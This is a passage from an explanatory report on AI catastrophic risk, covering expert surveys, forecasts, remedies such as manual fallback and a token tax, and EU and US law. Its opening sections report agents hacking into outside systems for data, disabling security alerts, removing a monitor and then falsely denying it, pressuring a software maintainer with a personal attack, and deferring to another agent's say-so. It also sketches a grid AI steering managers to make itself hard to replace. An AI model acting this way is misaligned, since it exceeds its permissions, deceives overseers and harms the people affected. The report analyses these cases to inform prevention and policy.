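The benign explanation is that the agent pursued an ordinary research task too persistently. Its only goal seems to have been to get the data. OpenAI found no evidence that it looked at personal information, deleted anything or kept its access for later, and a system that sought power for its own sake would probably have kept its access. Like the agents at Hugging Face, it lacked the safeguards that public models have.

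But the agent tried one target after another, so the break-in wasn't an accident. Whether it was misalignment in the narrow sense depends on whether the agent recognised that it had no permission, which its written reasoning might show. The hacking exercises gave the agents in July a reason to think about hacking, but the agent in June had no such reason, so this kind of behaviour could occur in almost any job where an agent can reach the internet and the information it needs isn't public.

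### Agents that weakened their monitors

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems it uses to catch misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both:

- On 3 October, an agent was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. It treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.
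- In a case that OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setting. It removed the program's monitor to match the version it was copying, then told the user that it hadn't.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that their routine instructions allowed weakening them. OpenAI thinks this may be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hasn't ruled out a particular tendency to evade monitoring and has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

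The false denial is the most worrying detail, though language models also make false statements about their work when they have nothing to hide. Two incidents are too few to show whether agents leave out monitors by mistake, but comparing how often they leave out monitors and other components could. Suppose agents that copy programs leave out 2% of ordinary components by mistake. If they also leave out about 2% of monitors, they are probably being careless. If they leave out 10% of monitors, something about monitors is making them do it. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

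Losing the monitors through carelessness is still dangerous, because a misaligned agent could do much more damage on a system where an earlier agent had switched off the alerts by mistake.

### When the causes mix

Instead of overloading the line itself, the misaligned grid system could tell managers, correctly, that they would save money by dismissing the engineers who know how to run the grid by hand. The managers would do this willingly, and months later the system would be much harder to replace. The dismissals would look like an ordinary business decision to an investigator.

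An AI system could also pressure unwilling people. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer who maintained a popular piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Agents can also influence each other. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent held back because it thought the next step was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted that it could.

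Misuse and misalignment can also be hard to separate. An AI system that someone had made secretly loyal to them would look misaligned to everyone else. And a system with no aims of its own can still be extremely dangerous if it supplies the skill a person needs to carry out a harmful plan.

Dependence on AI makes every kind of misalignment more damaging. Once the company had dismissed those engineers, the same blackout would last much longer, even though the AI system would be no more misaligned. Gradual disempowerment would have the same effect across society, so a fault in an AI system's aims that would be minor today could be catastrophic in twenty years.

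### Why the cause matters

The remedy for one cause may do nothing about another:

| Cause of the blackout | What could have prevented it | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Better security, or arresting the gang | Giving the grid company's system better aims |
| Misalignment | Detecting the system's aim, or limiting what it controlled | More weather data |
| Accident | More weather data, or a rule to ask a person in unusual conditions | Searching for hidden aims |
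| Structural harm | Different start times for different cars | Improving any one assistant |

Mistaking misalignment for an accident is more dangerous than the reverse, because engineers will add data and leave a misaligned system in control. If they mistake an accident for misalignment, they may scrap a useful system and buy another with the same gap in its data. Accidents are probably far more common, but it still makes sense to check for misalignment whenever a system runs something important.

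Operators can switch an AI system off or retrain it, but punishing it would achieve little, so responsibility has to fall on people. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests holding developers to a higher standard if their agent does harm intentionally than if it does so by mistake. This would encourage developers to look for harmful aims before they release a system. It could also encourage them to describe every incident as a mistake, so outsiders would need access to the logs.

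Coker reports that after the Medicare breach, the Australian government asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. This is hard to answer because hacking laws usually require a person to have intended the intrusion, and OpenAI's researchers had asked only for facts about health spending. Negligence may be easier to establish, since it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. In the electric car case, even a negligence claim might fail, because no owner or manufacturer was careless.

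People may also blame the wrong party. Hugging Face at first suspected that another AI company had attacked it on purpose, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. The attack did come from a leading AI company, OpenAI, but nobody there had ordered it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

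## How likely do experts think such catastrophes are, and why do they disagree?

No existential catastrophe has happened yet, so estimates of how likely one is come from asking people rather than from past rates. In the largest recent study, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the study's threshold for a catastrophe was far below an existential one. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to 20% or more. People disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, how fast companies and governments will adopt it, and how well institutions will respond.

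### The study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause within five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no extra measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm included these:

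| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |

Two of these figures, the 17% and the 7%, come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

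"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, including with biological or autonomous weapons, so the 21% estimate covers more than cyberattacks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accidental failure. The two categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a pathogen would belong in both.

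Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The study doesn't show where the actual chance falls between these two figures, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the estimates for individual risks.

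### What "catastrophic" meant

The scale covered ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a worldwide loss of privacy, and the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

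A single large market fall could cause losses of more than $100 billion. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than 40 times that much in one week of November 2026. But the scale describes this level as "economic collapse", so some experts may not have counted an ordinary market fall. Others clearly did think about money. One panellist justified a high rating for false information by noting that scams already cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year.

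Environmental harm shows how easy the threshold is to reach. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage. Data centres emit about 180 million tonnes a year, which would do roughly $170 billion of damage over five years. An expert who counted this damage would have to call it catastrophic, although five years of those emissions would warm the planet by only about 0.0004 °C. Similarly, the blackout in Spain and Portugal ended within 16 hours but fits the scale's example of an infrastructure collapse, "multiple countries without power".

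Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be better grouped with 100 million deaths than with one million.

These figures are therefore not probabilities of an existential catastrophe. Converting them would require an estimate of how often such a catastrophe becomes permanent. If 1 in 1,000 did (an invented figure), a 21% chance of catastrophe would mean a 0.02% chance of permanent loss. For gradual disempowerment, however, the five-year horizon makes the figures understate the risk, because the process might take decades and could be well under way in 2030 without having caused anything the scale would register.

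### Who answered

The researchers invited 826 people who were in a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts or had been nominated by participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers also put up a public form for volunteers and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

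People who study AI risks professionally and agree to answer a long survey about them are probably more worried than other AI experts. The respondents also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. They say their results broadly match those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose standard, since 21% is within an order of magnitude of 2.1%.

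However, the panel finished before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its members might be more worried about cyberattacks today.

The order of the risks isn't very reliable either, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap: 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. The study does show that specialists take power centralisation about as seriously as weapons and cyberattacks, and expect modest precautions to leave a large part of both risks in place. However, each expert had to imagine what those precautions would be, because the researchers deliberately described them in a single sentence.

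### A European panel on democracy

A smaller study asked specifically about threats to democratic societies. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed European policymakers, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry. In the first round, in April and May 2024, 22 people chose up to three risks from a list of eight:

| Risk to democratic societies | Number who chose it | Share |
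|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 12 | 55% |
| Disinformation | 10 | 45% |
| Bias and discrimination | 9 | 41% |
| Job losses and inequality | 7 | 32% |
| Safety and security of advanced AI | 5 | 23% |

In the larger study, 23.5% put power centralisation among their top three concerns, less than half the share among the Europeans. But the Europeans chose from a list of 8 risks, and the larger panel chose from 24. Somebody choosing three risks at random would pick any given one 37.5% of the time from the shorter list and 12.5% of the time from the longer one. Relative to chance, the larger panel chose power centralisation more often than the Europeans did.

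The 55% is 12 people's choice of a concern, not a probability that democracy will end. They were also thinking about companies, not governments.

### Forecasts of extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, because both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

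Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to the full definition of an existential catastrophe. The median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers about the same outcome caused by losing control of AI, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. Many of them are evidently rough impressions, and a change of wording can double the median.

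The newest warnings are more alarming but don't include a probability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as reported in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). That month, several Anthropic employees said the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, according to *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). "Could" is compatible with a 1% chance or a 90% chance. These employees may know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they have no special knowledge of how well governments or power companies would cope.

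### How fast will AI improve?

In 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. But over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They seem to have disagreed much more about when this might happen than about whether it could.

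Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed. He describes a common view among people who work on AI safety, who expect AI to do most of the work of improving AI within a few years (recursive self-improvement). They expect this to quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at almost everything, and the world to change radically soon afterwards. Each of these claims combines a direction with a speed, so someone can accept that AI will eventually build better AI but expect it to take decades.

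Newport also argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that technologists have talked about self-improving machines since the 1960s. He may be right that important ideas are missing, but confident predictions about what AI can't soon do have a poor record, as the Olympiad forecasts show. Several of the dangers outside war could also arise without superintelligence.

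### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, not something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

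Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide technological change into three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people gradually adopt the products and adapt to them. Language models are an example of the first stage and AI code editors of the second. The third stage starts with individuals making simple apps and may lead to software tailored to each person. A model's test scores are weak evidence of progress in the later stages, because a product must also be useful and reliable. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it.

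Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers demand proof of safety. They also think many jobs will turn into supervising AI. This should give societies time to notice and fix problems. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter far more than a sudden catastrophe.

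Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also criticise people who came round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. They argue that anyone who changes their mind about the whole future of AI because of one product can't have had very good evidence.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan makes the more important qualification that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification makes his view easier to defend but less reassuring, because many of the worried experts expect such a discontinuity.

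Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of their timetable. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She also expects their predictions about forecasting and persuasion to fail, including their prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing people's views on policy, which is a different task but makes that prediction look less likely to hold.

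*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes something like AGI over the next few decades and could then replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan's comments seem to describe such a path. The objection matters for gradual disempowerment because people could lose their bargaining power even if AI spreads slowly, over forty years rather than five.

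Slow adoption also protects against some dangers better than others. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Slow adoption may even make cyberattacks worse by delaying new defences. The argument that AI is a normal technology is therefore much stronger for jobs than for cyberattacks.

### Would institutions adapt in time?

Extra time helps only if institutions use it. In the European study, 81% of the first-round panel thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The panel strongly supported international rules for AI, but only 28% thought robust ones were likely by the end of the decade. One expert noted that the European Union's AI Act had taken years to draft, but many people still considered it rushed. Ojanen and colleagues found that experts cared more about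 whether authorities had the resources to enforce the law than whether its wording covered every future technology.

Jedlička is more optimistic about society as a whole, because he expects people to resist harmful changes even when governments are slow. Governments' past record is mixed, since they dealt with damage to the ozone layer much faster than with CO2 emissions.

Trust in institutions can change a forecast a great deal. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for the six premises of his argument about power-seeking AI, each assuming the ones before it:

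65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The fifth number is the chance that AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Someone who expected people to regain control might put it at 10%, which would lower the total to 1.3%, while someone who doubted they would might put it at 90%, for a total of 11.6%. Their totals would differ by a factor of nine even if they agreed about everything else.

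## What would reduce these risks, and is aligning AI enough?

Aligning AI, so that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want, would remove one of the four causes of harm and leave most of the other three. An aligned system could still help a dictator, and millions of them could still take people's jobs. Most remedies for the remaining causes are old ideas, such as backup controls and divided authority, and nobody has tested them against advanced AI. The main AI laws and bills deal mostly with cyberattacks and loss of control, and hardly at all with the economy.

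### Which remedy suits which cause?

Very roughly, the main remedies would help with the four causes as follows:

| Remedy | Misuse | Misaligned aims | Accident | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does what its user wants | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| AI that refuses dangerous requests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manual fallback | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Varied suppliers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
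| Divided control over government AI | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Taxes on AI, or shared ownership of it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring across sectors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Being able to run systems by hand when automation fails helps a little with all of these risks, because people can do it without knowing why a system failed. It can't prevent the first failure, but it can stop a blackout from lasting for months. Taxes are one of the few remedies aimed at the loss of wages, though they do nothing to prevent cyberattacks.

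### What would alignment leave?

If every AI system shared its user's aims, OpenAI's agents would not have broken into Hugging Face to pass a test. Achieving such alignment would be an enormous gain, because a misaligned system may resist correction. It would also prevent some accidents, but a system with the right aims could still cause others by misjudging unfamiliar conditions.

The rest depends on whom the system is aligned with. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders a military AI system to surround the parliament. A system aligned with the president obeys without delay, whereas many South Korean soldiers moved slowly when they were sent to parliament in 2024. A system aligned with the law refuses, unless a court full of the president's allies has declared the order legal. A system that follows its own judgment of what is good for the country might refuse even then, but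 it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

Better alignment could make a coup easier, because plotters can't currently be sure that an AI system will stay loyal to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 4% chance of permanently disempowering people and a human dictator using AI has a 1% chance. If making AI perfectly obedient removed the first risk and doubled the second, the total would fall from about 5% to 2%. In a case like this, alignment could be the most valuable single step and still leave a large risk.

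### Running essential services without AI

Manual fallback has the best record of these remedies. It helped Ukrainian operators restore power within hours in 2015. In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, and many of its plants switched to manual operation, though the attack still cost the company roughly $70 million. Some long-retired workers came back to help because they knew how to do the work manually. In twenty years, there may be no workers left with that knowledge.

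A fallback lasts only if staff keep practising it, which costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something fails. Organisations can revive a lost skill if they notice in time. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an attack could disable satellite navigation.

Using several suppliers limits how far one fault can spread. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn of a "monoculture effect", in which hundreds of services rely on the same model and inherit its errors. Suppose 30 power companies use one AI model with a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. Each year there is a 1% chance that all 30 fail together. If they split evenly between three unrelated models, the chance that at least ten companies fail rises to about 3%, but the chance that all 30 fail drops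 to one in a million. The average number of failures stays the same, but companies that failed would nearly always have neighbours that could help.

Real models are related, however, and Hacker and colleagues also describe failures that occur in several at once because developers trained them on similar data. If the three models had even a 0.1% yearly chance of a shared fault, total failure would be about a thousand times more likely than calculated. A power company would need to consider how its suppliers built their models, as well as how many suppliers it has.

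*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check whether errors across many important uses could combine into a catastrophe, and to have a way of deactivating a system that misbehaves. But this guidance is voluntary and mainly for developers, who don't decide whether a water company keeps enough engineers to run its pumps.

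### Who should be able to give the orders?

A limit on control can fail to cover the more dangerous person. American nuclear launch crews work under a two-person rule, so no single officer can fire a missile. But the rule doesn't protect against a rogue president, who can order a launch alone and would be a greater danger than a rogue officer in an executive coup.

Limits on government AI would therefore have to bind the people at the top. A law could require a court or a committee with opposition members to approve any use of AI for force or mass surveillance inside the country. It could also give legislators access to records of what officials asked the systems to do, and require outsiders to test the systems for secret loyalties. The evidence for such measures comes from human institutions, like the South Korean parliament that voted to end martial law. The measures work only while the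 people with the power to refuse are independent, so a government that has already packed the courts could probably satisfy all of them.

### The token tax

The main proposals for the economy are meant to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if wages fell. In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues proposed one of the most specific, a token tax, which is a surcharge on the tokens an AI model processes, collected at the point of sale. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents.

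The tax revenue goes to the country where the customer is. A country with no AI companies of its own could therefore tax the AI its people use, and an AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres abroad.

An AI company could cheat by reporting too few tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, and a reasoning model also produces tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the figures in up to three stages:

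1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has long done something similar with oil, taxing it at an official price instead of the price the seller reports.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show auditors how the model produced its output.

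Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do the first two stages reliably. For now, every audit would need the third, which companies are likely to resist because it could expose their trade secrets. Their comparison of taxes still rates the token tax as highly auditable, which seems premature. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would escape all three stages. To catch such businesses, they suggest research into an international register of advanced chips.

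They also respond to five objections:

- **It would drive AI companies away.** High taxes do influence where inventors and technology companies move. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small companies and introduce the tax gradually, once AI profits become very large.
- **It would slow the spread of cheap AI.** They give the same answer, and add that unemployment and inequality would do more harm than higher prices.
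- **The United States or China could block it.** The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. A group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, would be harder to threaten.
- **A tax on computing power would be simpler.** They accept that it may be easier to audit, but say that it would shrink as models became more efficient, even if they replaced just as much human work.
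- **It would be a bureaucratic nightmare.** They expect the cost to be small compared with the revenue governments could otherwise lose.

The fourth answer doesn't fit their own design, because their example is a tax set as a percentage of the price. A fixed charge per token would stay the same when a model became twice as efficient, but if competition then halved the price, a percentage tax on the same work would halve too.

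A bigger problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI services that one business sells to another, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. Someone who paid for an AI tutor would be taxed, but a company that replaced its accountants with AI presumably wouldn't. Since the tax is meant to make replacing workers less attractive, the exemption leaves out the most important case.

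The tax might also raise too little. In the earlier example, where AI triples output to 300, restoring workers' income took a transfer of 45. A 10% token tax would raise 45 only if people spent 450 on tokens, which is more than the whole economy produces. Even with a 50% tax, they would have to spend 90, or 30% of output.

Taxing the owners' income, which was 285 in that example, would raise the same amount at a rate of about 16%, and existing tax offices could collect it. But companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whom Irwin and colleagues follow, also argue that consumption taxes discourage saving and investment less. The token tax looks more useful as one source of revenue among several, especially for countries without AI companies, than as the main way to support people who have lost their wages.

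Any of these taxes would be hard to time. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law early, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens, but to start collecting only when AI profits are very large. A law could do both by specifying in advance the profit level at which collection starts, though a later legislature could repeal it. Either tax would also make the government depend on money from AI companies, much as oil states depend on oil.

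### Watching for harms that build up

After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch the financial system as a whole, because supervisors who examined one bank at a time had missed dangers from the links between banks. A similar body for AI could check whether power grids, hospitals and labour markets were all taking longer to recover from disruptions at the same time.

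Companies that assess an AI model separately from the platform that carries it can easily miss harms the two cause together. Suppose a model gives the wrong election date once in 10,000 answers. That error rate looks fairly safe in a laboratory, but if a search engine shows the model's answers to 50 million voters, about 5,000 of them get the wrong date. Hacker and colleagues therefore want companies to assess the model and the platform together.

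Nobody has shown that monitoring can predict a collapse, and even a correct warning is useless if nobody acts on it. The European board can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't order a bank to do anything. Still, monitoring is cheaper than most of the other measures, and it would help settle whether harms from AI are accumulating.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but regulators presume that those who follow it are meeting the parts of the Act it covers. The code lists four specified systemic risks:

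- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons**, if a model makes them easier to build or use.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the code's list of four systemic risks for leaving out environmental harm and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Another part of the code tells companies to look for further systemic risks and to consider the environment and fundamental rights when they do. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will give these risks much attention when the code focuses so clearly on the four. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the EU's approach as broader than the American one because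 it counts environmental harm and violations of rights. Both descriptions are fair, since European rules mention these harms but do much less to make companies look for them than for the four listed risks.

They also object that the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. False statements, for example, generally become rarer as models improve, so the Act may not cover them even if they reach millions of people. A model could also stop counting as a systemic risk because a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before.

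Leaving out the environment matters little for existential risk, because data centres' emissions cause so little warming. The four specified risks also leave out mass unemployment and a leader who uses obedient AI to seize power, and these omissions matter more. Hacker and colleagues' test cases are discrimination, false information and environmental damage, so their proposals don't fill these gaps either.

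### What American law covers, and what Congress might add

California's law on the most advanced AI models is about a year old. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying it to matter worldwide. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the text, as CounselStack reproduces it, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

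The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, had the same exclusion (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). Presumably this keeps a safety law from interfering with ordinary military work. However, leaders who dismantle a democracy from inside often do so lawfully, for example by appointing loyal judges and then seeking their approval.

According to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan, the July version also required at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, "in a single incident". A cyberattack on a power grid could easily meet that test, but twenty years of falling wages could not, however much people lost, because they would involve no single incident or property damage.

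In early December 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.
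- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised version, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

On Hashim and colleagues' account of the bills, the four channels fare as follows:

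| Channel | EU code's four specified risks | US bills |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Covered | Covered |
| Climate | Not covered | Not covered |
| Democracy | Partly, as harmful manipulation | Indirectly, through control of dangerous models |
| Economy | Not covered | Indirectly, if the SAFE AI Act slowed AI progress |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it could also require companies to keep people involved in AI research, in effect letting the government ban fully automated research. Its sponsors propose emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. By then, if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind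 the best closed ones, anyone could download a model as capable as the best closed models of 11 to 14 months from now.

The White House is acting before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues describe licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor has some reason to please the company that chooses and pays it, which is an argument for the government testers in the SAFE AI Act.

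### When one remedy makes another danger worse

Government testers and licences would make misuse harder, but they would also concentrate power in the government. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so a president planning to stay in office illegally could use the power to block models against companies that refused to cooperate, while the government kept the strongest AI for itself. Letting courts overturn a block quickly and giving some of the testing to organisations the president can't dismiss would reduce this danger. Both measures would also make it slower to stop a model that really was dangerous.

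Open-weight models give criminals AI without safeguards, but they also ensure that a would-be dictator's opponents have fairly good AI. Restricting only the models that show dangerous hacking or weapons skills in tests seems better than a complete ban or no limits, although nobody can recall a released model if the tests missed something.

Even the token tax has this problem. To collect it, cloud companies would need detailed records of how much AI each customer used, and the proposed chip register would show who could run large models privately. A repressive government would find the records and the register useful. Irwin and colleagues want the checks to preserve privacy, but they list how to do so among the problems researchers still have to solve.

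Slowing AI down would delay its benefits, but the harm to the climate looks small. The 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 that the IEA thinks AI could save in 2035 would come from existing applications, so pausing work on stronger models needn't delay those savings. Even a two-year delay, which would add 2.8 billion tonnes, would warm the planet by only about 0.001 °C. Any delay to scientific breakthroughs would be a larger loss.

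It is harder to judge how much a slowdown would harm cyber defence. It would delay machine-checked software, but if every developer slowed down, attackers would also have to wait for better models, and water companies would have longer to replace old controllers. If only the most careful developers slowed down, attackers could use other developers' models while defenders lost some of their best tools. Developers could reduce this loss by giving new models to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but then a few companies would decide whose hospitals and power stations got protection early.
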